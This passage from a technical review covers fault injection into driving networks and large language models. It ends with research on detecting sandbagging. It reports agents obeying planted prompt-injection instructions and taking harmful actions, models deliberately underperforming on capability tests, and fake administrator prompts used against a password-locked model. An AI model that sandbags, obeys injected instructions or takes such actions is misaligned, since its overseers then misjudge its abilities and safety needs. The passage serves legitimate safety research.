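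In OpenPilot, corrupting the top 50 weights instead of random ones raised the hazard rate almost ninefold, but accidents stayed rare. Schmedding and colleagues attribute the rarity of accidents to the driver, who takes over when OpenPilot detects a problem. The most common alert appears when the planning software cannot find a feasible way to steer, accelerate or brake. It appeared in 19.8% of runs with random faults but only 4.0% of runs with faults in the top 50 weights. Faults in the top 50 weights apparently led more often to plans that were feasible but wrong, which this check does not catch.

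The paper does not state how many runs used the top 50 weights. A 0.2% rate of collisions with the car ahead implies at least several hundred runs, so the experiment must have used each weight several times.

Most of the 50 highest-ranked weights were in the early layers of both networks. In four corrupted versions of Learning by Cheating, faults in layers 10, 30 and 37 caused accidents in every run, while a fault in layer 38 caused them in 84.7% of runs. Limiting the range of activations prevented the accidents only for the faults in layers 10 and 30. Single-bit flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple and double flips at any position, and single-bit flips in the fraction caused the fewest.

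Schmedding and colleagues count 5,765,123,072 possible double flips in Supercombo, which is 5,811,616 weights × 32 × 31. This counts flipping bit 3 and then bit 7 separately from flipping bit 7 and then bit 3, although both leave the same corrupted weight. The number of distinct double flips is half as large, about 2.9 billion. For the same reason, their count of 173 billion triple flips is six times too high, and the correct figure is about 28.8 billion.

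### Choosing the bits and the moment together

Zhao and colleagues retested Taylor-guided injection on OpenPilot in 2026 and found that it caused hazards little more often than no injection. With faults in the top 50 weights, the car never followed another vehicle too closely and left its lane in 1% of runs, the same as without faults. With faults in the top 20, hazards from following too closely rose to 3%.

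This does not refute the earlier study, because the faults were different. Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in these comparison runs, which changes a weight by twice its magnitude. Two random bits in a 32-bit weight include at least one exponent bit 44% of the time, and exponent flips can do much more damage. Zhao and colleagues also introduced their faults in the middle of the drive instead of at the start.

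STAFI uses the Taylor score only to shortlist 100 weights. It then flips candidate bits one at a time and measures how far each flip pushes the predicted path in a chosen direction, such as forwards or to the left. It keeps the most effective flip and repeats the search for the next one. During the drive, STAFI triggers faults only in dangerous situations. It uses acceleration faults when the car is close to a slower vehicle, and steering faults when the car is near the edge of its lane at speed.

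Zhao and colleagues ran 400 simulations, covering four traffic situations and five types of fault. The car followed too closely in 42.25% of runs and left its lane dangerously in 76%. When they injected faults into the same bits at a random moment, the rates were 31% and 68%, so most of the effect came from the choice of bits. Choosing the moment had more effect on how quickly hazards appeared, shortening the average time from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. When faults steered the car to the right, the average time to an accident was only 1.6 seconds longer than the average time to a hazard, which leaves a driver little time to react.

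The paper's headline figure is that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the best alternative. This is the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 42.25% and 76%, divided by 4%, the corresponding sum for the top 20 weights. One of those four percentage points also appears in the fault-free runs, so the ratio depends heavily on a very small number.

The method also worked on a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. In two of the traffic situations, the car followed too closely in 35% of runs and left its lane in 50%.

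Zhao and colleagues chose double flips on the grounds that standard error-correcting memory cannot repair them, but this holds only when both flips fall in the same protected block. STAFI can choose bits in two different weights, and if these lie in separate blocks, the memory would repair both.

### Predicting which faults remove the safety margin

DriveFI, a tool by Jha and colleagues, searches for faults that make a safe situation dangerous. It uses the safety margin δ from the previous section, which is positive while the car can stop in time. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

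The candidate faults were of 41 types, all in the outputs of the driving software's modules. Some set the throttle, brake or steering to its maximum or minimum, others doubled or halved a measured speed, and others made an obstacle disappear. Each type could be injected at any of the 2,400 camera frames in a simulated drive, so there were 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 candidates per drive. Simulating all of them at nine minutes each would take 615 days.

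DriveFI avoids most of these simulations by predicting each fault's effect with a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each variable's values depends on the variables that feed into it. The variables include the objects the car perceives, its speed and position, the planner's raw commands, and the final throttle, brake and steering values. The links follow the flow of data through the driving software and connect each moment to the next. Jha and colleagues trained the network on drives with and without random faults.

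DriveFI first records the variables at every frame of a fault-free drive. For each frame and fault type, it then sets the corrupted variable to its faulty value and predicts the car's speed and heading one step later. It uses these predictions to calculate the new stopping distance and margin. Finally, it runs full simulations of only the faults predicted to remove the margin.

When DriveFI sets a variable to its faulty value, it also cuts the links from that variable's usual causes. In normal driving, a high throttle value is evidence that the road ahead is clear, because the planner would not otherwise have chosen it. When a fault sets the throttle, the value is no longer evidence about the road.

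In one example, the car is driving at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle moves into its lane, cutting the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, the margin becomes negative, and even full braking cannot prevent a crash.

DriveFI selected 561 faults in less than four hours, and full simulation confirmed 460 of them (82%) as hazards. About 95% of the hazards were collisions involving a pedestrian, and the rest were lane violations. The critical faults fell in only 68 of 7,200 frames. Many of these frames showed the moment when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. Others showed bends with no vehicle ahead to follow.

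Because the 561 faults came from three drives, the full list of candidates had 295,200 entries, not 98,400. The paper's claim of a 3,690-fold speed-up compares 615 days for one drive with the four hours needed to select faults from all three, and leaves out the 54 hours of simulation that confirmed the selected faults. The speed-up is still very large, about 760-fold, when all three drives and the confirmation time are counted.

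The contrast with the 5,000 random injections is less clear-cut than it looks, because at least 2,400 of them flipped bits in the GPU running NVIDIA's driving system, whereas the guided faults set whole variables to extreme values in Baidu's system, Apollo. If all 5,000 had come from the Apollo list, they should have included about eight of the 460 confirmed hazards. A fairer comparison is with the same types of fault injected at random moments, and again no single fault caused a hazard.

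Many of the selected faults were also outside any neural network. Of the selected faults, 24% changed the throttle value and 18% changed the input to the controller that smooths the car's commands. Another 15% changed the type assigned to an obstacle, which a fault inside a perception network could plausibly cause. DriveFI never selected the output of the camera's object classifier, probably because the software combines it with data from other sensors.

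Jha and colleagues did not simulate every candidate fault, so they could measure DriveFI's precision but not its recall, the share of all critical faults that its Bayesian network found. The network models the relationships between variables as roughly linear, so it may miss faults whose effects are strongly non-linear.

### Where faults do the most damage

More recent work compares the stages of a driving system. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected a small NVIDIA robotics computer to a driving simulator and flipped bits in its registers. Faults in the control software reduced the rate of successful drives the most, followed by faults in planning and then perception. Control faults act directly on the vehicle, while later stages can often correct an error in perception. *VAP* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Autoware, another driving system, whose early stages mask many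 errors.

*FaultGene* mainly speeds up test writing. A language model turns a description of a fault into a driving scenario that the simulator can run, which cuts the estimated preparation time per type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. *FaultGene* does not search for the most dangerous faults.

These findings differ from the OpenPilot results, where faults in a perception network caused many hazards, probably because the errors last for different lengths of time. A flipped register bit may spoil only one frame, whereas a corrupted weight spoils every frame. Similarly, in random tests by Jha and colleagues, setting the throttle to maximum for a single frame caused no hazard, but holding it there for 30 frames in a row did.

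The same explanation fits a study of robots in which the planner was more fragile than the controller. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected errors into JARVIS-1, an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model plans the task, and a smaller network chooses each action. The agent's success rate collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits flipped in the planner's calculations, but the controller tolerated error rates about 5,000 times higher, up to about 1 in 10,000. The controller makes a new decision at every step and can correct its mistakes, whereas a bad plan misdirects the agent for hundreds of steps. The planner also does about 50 times as much arithmetic per call, so the same error rate probably causes more errors in each call.

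Xie and colleagues traced part of the planner's weakness to normalisation. In one case, an error raised a layer's average from 5.36 to 9.93. The planner uses that average to rescale the layer, so the error distorted the layer's other values too. Such interactions between values could also break BinFI's assumption.

Timing mattered in Minecraft too. Errors did little harm while the agent was looking for a tree, but they could prevent it from finishing once it had started to chop. The controller's scores were nearly equal across actions during the search and strongly favoured one action during the chopping. Xie and colleagues used this difference to decide when they could safely lower the chip's voltage, and testers could use it to decide when to inject a fault.

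Other researchers inject errors outside the network. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a guided search over camera and lidar faults in Apollo. The search found more safety violations than a version without the guidance. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information that perception passes to the driving software. They simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection, about half with altered information. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and delays all raised the odds of a collision. Shifting objects in a straight line reduced the car's distance from other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds. Testers can use such results to decide which perception errors to worry about, but not to determine whether a fault inside the network can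 produce them.

### What the fault-free drives missed

The fault-free runs in these studies showed little sign of danger. Jha and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times without faults and recorded no hazards. In the Apollo scenario they describe in most detail, the car's median closest distance to an obstacle was 11.19 metres without faults and 0.32 metres with guided faults.

Findings about the car's defences and the traffic around it are more useful than the unsurprising finding that a car drives worse with a corrupted network. Tests of OpenPilot exposed faults that its planning check often misses. DriveFI identified moments, such as a pedestrian's first appearance, when the car has little room for error, whatever the cause.

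Fault-free testing might have found some of these moments too. Jha and colleagues compare one type of fault with a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The car ahead changed lanes and revealed another vehicle, which Autopilot recognised too late. They attribute the crash to a design problem in perception, not a hardware fault, so a test with the right traffic could have exposed the problem without fault injection.

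The fault-free baseline was also narrow, because it repeated the same few drives. By the earlier formula for zero failures, 50 clean runs show only that the hazard rate in that scenario is probably below about 6%. None of the three driving studies spent a similar amount of simulator time varying the traffic and weather without faults. Injection found dangers that these drives had missed, but broader ordinary testing might have found them too.

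### Why a hit rate is not a failure rate

A guided campaign reports a hit rate, the share of its chosen faults that cause a hazard. The risk in service also depends on how often each of those faults occurs. If p(s) is the probability that a fault strikes site s, and h(s) is the probability that a fault there causes a hazard, the overall probability of a hazard is

F = p(s₁)h(s₁) + p(s₂)h(s₂) + … + p(s_N)h(s_N)

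*Thales* (2022) uses a similar product to measure the vulnerability of AI chips, multiplying the probability of each fault by the network's accuracy under that fault. A guided hit rate is the average of h over the chosen sites, so it leaves out p.

In OpenPilot, protecting only the top 50 of Supercombo's 5,811,616 weights would barely reduce the risk from random memory errors. If a double flip is equally likely to strike any weight, it has about a 9 in a million chance of hitting one of those 50. Double flips in those weights cause hazards 22.7% of the time, so the probability that a random double flip hits one of them and causes a hazard is about 2 in a million. Random double flips cause hazards 2.6% of the time overall, so the top 50 weights account for only about 1 in 13,000 of those hazards.

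Using a guided search to choose when to inject a fault can mislead in the same way. DriveFI's critical frames made up less than 1% of the drives, and a brief fault has to occur during one of them to cause the predicted hazard. A corrupted weight can stay in memory until a dangerous moment, so choosing the moment overstates its risk less. The value of p is also unknown for DriveFI's faults. The 460 confirmed hazards are 0.16% of the 295,200 candidates, but nobody has measured how often a real fault sets the throttle to its maximum.

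Testers can correct for a guided choice of sites with importance sampling. They draw dangerous-looking sites more often than others, with known probabilities q(s), and multiply each result by p(s)/q(s) before averaging. This works only if every site that could cause a hazard has some chance of being selected. A campaign limited to 50 weights can never select the other 5.8 million, so no later weighting can recover F. *Thales* also points out that the best q would depend on each fault's effect, and measuring that in advance would mean running an entire test set for each of hundreds of billions of sites. One of its solutions is to sample according to p alone.

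Hit rates are more relevant to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who can flip chosen bits would not pick them at random. They are also useful for checking repairs. If engineers changed Apollo's planning software, reran the same 460 faults and found that hazards dropped to 50, they would know the change helps against most of those faults. They would still need a new search to find any weaknesses the change introduced.

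## Injecting faults into large language models

Unlike an image classifier, which runs once per image and then discards its activations, a large language model runs its whole network for every token it produces, and each run builds on the results of earlier ones. An error in one run can therefore affect all the text that follows, even if the fault never recurs.

### How an error spreads through an answer

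A language model answers a prompt in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, stores their keys and values in the key-value cache, and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it processes the newest token, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and uses the whole cache to choose the next token. It repeats this step until the answer is complete.

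At each step, the network gives every possible token a score. Testers usually have the model pick the token with the highest score, called greedy decoding, because random sampling would make even two golden runs differ. An error then changes the token only if it is large enough to overcome the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a score of 12.0 and "Sydney" 11.2. An error that adds 0.5 to "Sydney" has no visible effect, but one that adds 1.0 makes the model write "Sydney". The model then bases the rest of its answer on text that includes "Sydney", even if the hardware works perfectly from then on.

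An error can also spread through the cache without immediately changing a token. If a fault disturbs an early layer while the model processes one token, the later layers compute slightly wrong keys and values for that token, and every later token depends on them. Huang and colleagues note that such errors reach the cache, but elsewhere they write that decoding proceeds normally if a computation error does not change the current token, which overlooks the altered cache entries.

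*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) covers training faults like those Tyagi and colleagues studied. It describes how intermittent faults on a single GPU damaged the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Most researchers, however, inject faults into a trained model while it answers prompts.

### The LLMFI experiments

Huang and colleagues built a hook-based injector called LLMFI for *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026). They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a DeepSeek chat model and Google's Gemma, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, on 13 tasks. Seven tasks test reasoning, and two each test mathematics, programming and understanding of other languages.

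Each trial flipped one bit at a random place in the network, and each question had ten trials per setting. Computation faults changed activations, while memory faults changed weights, which stayed wrong for the rest of the answer. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (writing short programs), the two tasks where accuracy fell most.

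| Task | Stage | No fault | Computation fault | Memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Prefill | 83.71 | 82.81 | 82.05 |
| | First token | 83.71 | 79.47 | 83.12 |
| | Decoding | 83.71 | 83.71 | 83.71 |
| HumanEval | Prefill | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| | First token | 42.43 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| | Decoding | 42.43 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

Huang and colleagues report maximum drops of 4.25 percentage points for multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 for generative ones, which match the table apart from rounding. The faults reduced the number of correct BoolQ answers by about one in 20 and the number of correct programs by about one in eight.

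The first token matters so much in multiple-choice tasks because it is the answer. Later tokens are irrelevant, so faults during decoding had almost no effect. A computation fault at the first token disturbs the activations that determine the answer. A memory fault does less harm there because the model processes only one token with the damaged weight, whereas during prefill it processes the whole prompt. In programming tasks, a damaged weight affects every token of a long answer, so memory faults did more harm than computation faults at every stage.

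The low figures for decoding faults in programming are partly due to the test's design. LLMFI chose a random step out of as many as 512, and many programs end long before that. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that these two steps produce tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation, while an error in a word like "the" is easy to recover from.

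Most of the average accuracy loss comes from flips in a single bit position. When computation faults hit the top exponent bit during prefill, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits that bit one time in 16, so flips in that bit alone would lower average accuracy by 21.21/16, or about 1.3 points. The measured drop with random flips was also 1.3 points. An average loss of about one point therefore reflects many harmless flips and a few very damaging ones.

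### Where in the network the errors matter

A language model's network is a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention step combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The block adds its results to a running total and passes it to the next block. Accuracy was lowest when faults struck the last three or four blocks, though the difference was small. Huang and colleagues explain that later blocks rescale and dilute an error from an early block, while an error near the end has few blocks left to correct it. On a science quiz that Phi normally answers with 85.20% accuracy, faults in the first 29 blocks lowered accuracy to 81% to 82%, and faults in the last three lowered it to about 80%.

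The down-projection was the most sensitive layer in the last block. The feed-forward step expands each token's activations into a much longer list of numbers, which the down-projection compresses back to the original length. Computation faults in this layer cut BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues argue that expansion spreads an error over many values, while compression concentrates it. But LLMFI corrupts a layer's output, so an error injected at the down-projection appears after the compression. The layer's position may matter more, because in the last block it is the final matrix multiplication before the model scores the possible tokens. Testing the same layer in earlier blocks would help separate the two explanations.

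Random flips in the key-value cache lowered accuracy on the science quiz by an average of only 0.23 to 0.78 points, but the effect again varied widely. In one model, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in the cache of layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in the cache of layer 9. Huang and colleagues could not explain the pattern, which varied between tasks and models.

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports, as Huang and colleagues did, that integer formats are safer than floating-point ones. Versions of the Qwen2.5-7B model with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights kept nearly all of their accuracy when two bits in a weight were flipped.

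The two groups disagree about mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Huang and colleagues found that such a model from the Phi series lost less accuracy than its ordinary counterpart under memory faults, for example 0.7 points instead of 1.4 on the science quiz. They attribute this to the model using only 20% to 30% of its experts, so that many faults struck idle weights. Sun and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts version of Llama was slightly less reliable than the ordinary one on multiple-choice tasks but more reliable on generative ones. They note that an error can spread from one expert to later routers, which then select the wrong experts. When they injected faults only into the routers, 78.6% of runs selected different experts, and about half of those produced a different translation. Each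 group compared only one pair of models on this question, so the disagreement may be due to the particular models.

### Faults in GPU instructions

LLMFI cannot show the effects of faults in the bookkeeping around a calculation. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, from January 2026, covers such faults by flipping bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions read. It describes tests of two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, all with at most 3.2 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A100. The injector picked at random from all the instructions the GPU executed, and any change in the generated tokens counted as silent corruption.

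On average, a single flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If the flips acted independently, the expected figure for eight would be

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 85.9%

so there is little sign that the faults made each other worse. Crashes increasingly dominated as the number of faults rose, probably because a program that crashes can no longer deliver a wrong answer.

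Most of the instructions were arithmetic, and the most common kinds, such as additions and matrix multiplications, were among the least vulnerable. Shifts, logical operations and address calculations were much more vulnerable but rare. Errors in integer instructions mainly caused crashes, because GPUs use these instructions to calculate memory addresses. Floating-point instructions accounted for 59% of silent corruption. Address errors caused 11% of the 200 silently corrupted runs examined. In one of these runs, the GPU calculated the right value but wrote it to the wrong address.

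The earlier finding that flips in the lowest bits do almost no harm applies only to silent corruption. These flips silently corrupted less than 1% of runs, compared with up to 24% for bit 30, but they crashed about 17% of runs. A tiny change in an address can stop the program, so injecting faults only into activations, where tiny changes rarely matter, would make these bits look harmless.

Both studies found weak points near the end of the network. In the instruction-level tests, the most vulnerable component was the output layer, which turns the last block's activations into token scores. Normalisation layers were the most robust. The main LLMFI experiments did not cover the output layer. The studies disagree about the early blocks. In the larger Llama model, the first block had an error rate of almost 30%, far above the rates of later blocks, whereas in the LLMFI experiments early blocks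 were slightly safer than late ones. The instruction-level rates are less certain because the 5,000 injections were spread over 28 blocks, fewer than 180 for each, and the calculation uses only those that visibly disturbed the block.

Findings on how robust different tasks are also conflict. School mathematics problems were among the most robust tasks in the instruction-level study but the most fragile in Sun and colleagues' study, where accuracy fell by an average of 3.85% relative to the fault-free score. The instruction-level study used only one question or passage per task because tracing every instruction is slow, so its mathematics result may reflect that one problem more than mathematics in general.

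### How the answers go wrong

Sun and colleagues made more than 13 million injections and sorted wrong answers to mathematics problems into distorted ones, such as endless repetition, and subtly wrong ones. In one subtle case, a plus sign in the second step of a calculation became a minus sign, and the model reasoned fluently to a wrong result. Distorted text appeared in about 13% of outputs with memory faults and about 1% with computation faults. Flips in the fraction bits never caused distorted text. In most settings, more than half of the wrong answers were subtle. However, Sun and colleagues compared answers with the correct solution instead of a golden run, so some of these may be mistakes that the undamaged model also makes.

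Wen and colleagues studied small reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They flipped bits in the weights at rates from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand. At the lowest rates, wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were fluent but contained faulty logic. At higher rates, the models also mixed English with Chinese or stopped before finishing, and at the highest rates they produced meaningless tokens. In programming tasks, the models shifted abruptly from faulty logic to meaningless tokens.

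The results at the lowest bit-flip rates need careful interpretation. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so at one flip per trillion bits, only about one run in ten contains any flips. Much of the faulty logic at that rate probably came from errors the model makes without bit flips.

When a model uses a chain of thought, an error has more steps in which to spread, but the model also has more chances to correct it. Sun and colleagues found that using a chain of thought made models more reliable on reasoning tasks, because they could recover from corrupted tokens.

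### What accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials with random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model stored in 8-bit integers. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 (5.2%) its ability to predict text collapsed. The flip rate was extremely high, roughly 200,000 per trial, estimated from the model's size, but replaying the faults one at a time showed that some flips could cause the collapse on their own.

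Accuracy also conceals changes that cancel out:

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

If a fault spoils 5% of answers and corrects another 4%, accuracy falls by one point, even though 9% of answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Faults can correct answers in practice, since Sun and colleagues saw accuracy on one test of truthfulness rise under computation faults.

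Counting every changed answer as a failure has the opposite problem, because a changed answer can be as good as the original. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped bits in KV-cache blocks that many requests shared. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model almost always kept writing coherent text, but some of its answers changed. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests. In one case, the model's suggested labels for a drawing of an atom changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen", which are equally good.

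Their follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measures how often such changes do harm. It uses Qwen3-8B and starts from answers that were correct before the fault. The table gives the results for flips in the top fraction bit.

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
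| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A program or an explanation can be worded differently and still be right, but a short trivia answer has little room to change. Even the trivia figure is somewhat too high, because the automatic marking rejected some reworded answers. In the paper's own assessment, 47% of the changes did harm. The multiple-choice figure also needs to be compared with a baseline, because processing the questions in different batches made 1.5% of answers wrong even without a fault.

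Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault when it sampled several answers. On the trivia task, these were 11% of the questions and accounted for all of the harm. A tester can therefore find the vulnerable questions without injecting faults, but can't learn much about how a fault affects hard questions from the model's accuracy on easy ones.

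### Refusals, tool calls and harmful actions

The more important question for safety is whether an accidental fault can make a model break its rules or act dangerously. The evidence is limited and comes mainly from two studies published in October and November 2026.

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* includes a test of refusals. The model acted as a software company's support assistant, with instructions to decline requests for medical advice. It received 100 borderline medical questions written for the study. Of 2,670 combinations of a flip and a question that the model had handled correctly, 12 led to a forbidden medical claim. In these cases, the model began with the required refusal and then gave advice, for example by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. Eleven of the 30 flips caused at least one such failure, but all 12 failures came from the same two questions. A single flip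 can therefore break a refusal, but two questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen in service.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that act through tools such as messaging or banking software. They compared more than 2,400 clean runs with more than 4,300 in which they flipped two random bits of one weight and left the damage in place throughout the run.

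Some faults led to tool calls that did not follow the required format. The rate ranged from 2.3% for IBM's Granite4.1-30B to 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. The agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of these cases, either by noticing that nothing had changed or by comparing the failed call with the tool's specification. Rubey and colleagues do not report how often agents without faults made the same mistakes. Qwen3.8 completed 57% of its tasks with faults and 51% without, so most of its malformed calls were probably not due to the faults.

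In other runs, the agent repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. On a smart-home test, the main model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. The average length of its output rose by half, mainly because of these runs.

Software may reject a malformed tool call, but Rubey and colleagues also describe correctly formatted calls with the wrong content, including a misread number and an unjustified change to a transaction. These are the most dangerous kind of wrong tool call, but they give only examples and do not report how often faults produce them.

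They measured two other kinds of unsafe behaviour. AgentDojo plants instructions in some of the data an agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys them. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in charge of consequential decisions and records whether it takes a harmful action.

| Measure | Model | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed planted instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
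| | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Took a harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Random faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed planted instructions. However, this comparison includes only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task, so it would miss a fault that made the agent abandon the task and follow the attacker instead.

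The nine-point rise in harmful actions for Qwen3.6 could easily be chance, since the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 90 faulty runs per model. Harmful actions fell for the other two models. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effect of faults from normal variation between runs.

Rubey and colleagues repeated the whole AgentDojo test with one random double flip that had caused Qwen3.6 to obey a planted instruction. The fault raised the attack success rate from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks, 58% instead of 56%, so a check of its usefulness would not have revealed the damage. Because they chose this fault for having already caused a failure, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

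Neither study tested whether accidental faults make a model help with seriously dangerous requests, such as instructions for building a weapon. A campaign of this size would also be unlikely to find such a fault if it were rare. If one random fault in 10,000 disabled a model's refusals, 4,300 independent injections would include no such fault about 65% of the time.

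## Adding noise to find abilities a language model withholds

The injections described so far imitate faults that can occur in a chip or a program. Testers can also corrupt a language model's internals to learn whether the undamaged model is performing below its ability. This corruption doesn't need to resemble a real fault, but it must have a different effect on a model that withholds an ability than on one that doesn't.

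Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that capability tests help decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides a dangerous skill could be deployed with too few. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusals made for safety reasons. They also distinguish withholding that a developer builds in from withholding that emerges from what the model has learned.

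Most experiments use the built-in kind, because the researchers then know what the model can really do. They typically train a password-locked model, which does badly unless its prompt contains a password, so they can measure its true ability by supplying the password.

### Why changing the prompt can fail

An auditor who varies only the prompt has to find one that restores the withheld ability. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, one team built Cedar from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt began with a password, a string of reserved tokens that the original model had never seen in training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75% without the password and 90% with it.

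A second team, which didn't know the password, tried sixteen additional system prompts, including psalms, encouragement and fake administrator commands. Cedar gained less from them than the small, honest model it was imitating. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the auditors had no reliable measure of a normal gain. Cedar's mistakes didn't reveal that it was withholding abilities either, because they resembled those of a real, weaker model.

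### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, first posted in December 2024, proposed changing the model instead of the prompt. Their method replaces each weight w with

w′ = w + σz

where z is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A bit flip can change one weight enormously, whereas this noise changes every weight slightly. If a neuron receives inputs x₁ to xₙ, its sum shifts by a random amount with standard deviation

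σ√(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and σ = 0.001, that is 0.064.

The tester runs the same test at increasing values of σ and plots the accuracy. An honest model's accuracy should only fall, while a sandbagging model's may rise for a while if the noise disrupts the withholding before it destroys the ability. The table shows made-up results for a test with four options per question.

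| Noise strength σ | Honest model | Sandbagging model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 69% | 33% |
| 0.002 | 64% | 52% |
| 0.003 | 45% | 41% |
| 0.005 | 25% | 25% |

The usual summary is the improvement ratio,

ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise strength) / (average accuracy without noise)

which is 1.0 for the honest model and 52/30, or about 1.7, for the other.

The ratio can mislead when a model starts below chance. If a model deliberately picks wrong answers and scores 5%, noise that makes its choices random raises the score to the 25% expected by chance, a ratio of 5, without recovering any ability. Auditors should therefore compare the peak with chance as well as with the starting score. A score of 5% is itself suspicious, because a model can avoid the right answer that consistently only if it can identify it.

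Tice and colleagues instructed or trained models to underperform, and found that adding noise improved their performance across several architectures and sizes. They also report that Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, underperformed in one case without being told to, and that adding noise restored its full performance.

### Why withholding might break first

An early workshop version of the paper, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, suggests that underperforming on purpose adds complexity and may therefore be less stable than the ability. Noise raises accuracy only if it weakens the withholding by a larger proportion than the ability. Suppose a model's ability gives the correct answer a lead of 3 points over the next-best option, and the withholding mechanism subtracts 4, so the model answers wrongly by 1 point. If noise weakens both effects by half, the result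 is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer is still wrong. If it weakens the ability by 10% and the withholding by half, the result is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, and the answer becomes correct.

Research on where withholding takes place inside a model partly supports the idea. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their account, early layers record the intention to underperform along a single direction in the model's activations, and a later layer reads it and settles on an answer. They measured recovery as

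R = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

Resetting that one direction at one layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs with models prompted, fine-tuned or trained by reinforcement learning to sandbag. The median recovery was 96%.

A precise edit can easily break a mechanism that depends on one direction, but random noise is spread across all directions. Two of the three models have 4,096 activations at each point between layers, so a random push typically moves them along any one direction by only 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length. The rest of the push disturbs the other directions. The experiments by Tan and colleagues therefore explain why withholding can be fragile, but they don't show that noise will reliably disrupt it. Unlike noise, their edit requires examples of the model behaving honestly and dishonestly on the same questions, which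 an auditor wouldn't normally have.

The withheld ability may also be fragile, especially on long tasks. If noise leaves each step of a solution correct 95% of the time, a 20-step solution is fully correct only 36% of the time. A commenter on Roger (2025), *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, similarly objected that on very complex tasks, noise could destroy the ability long before it stops the deception.

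### Noise in the activations

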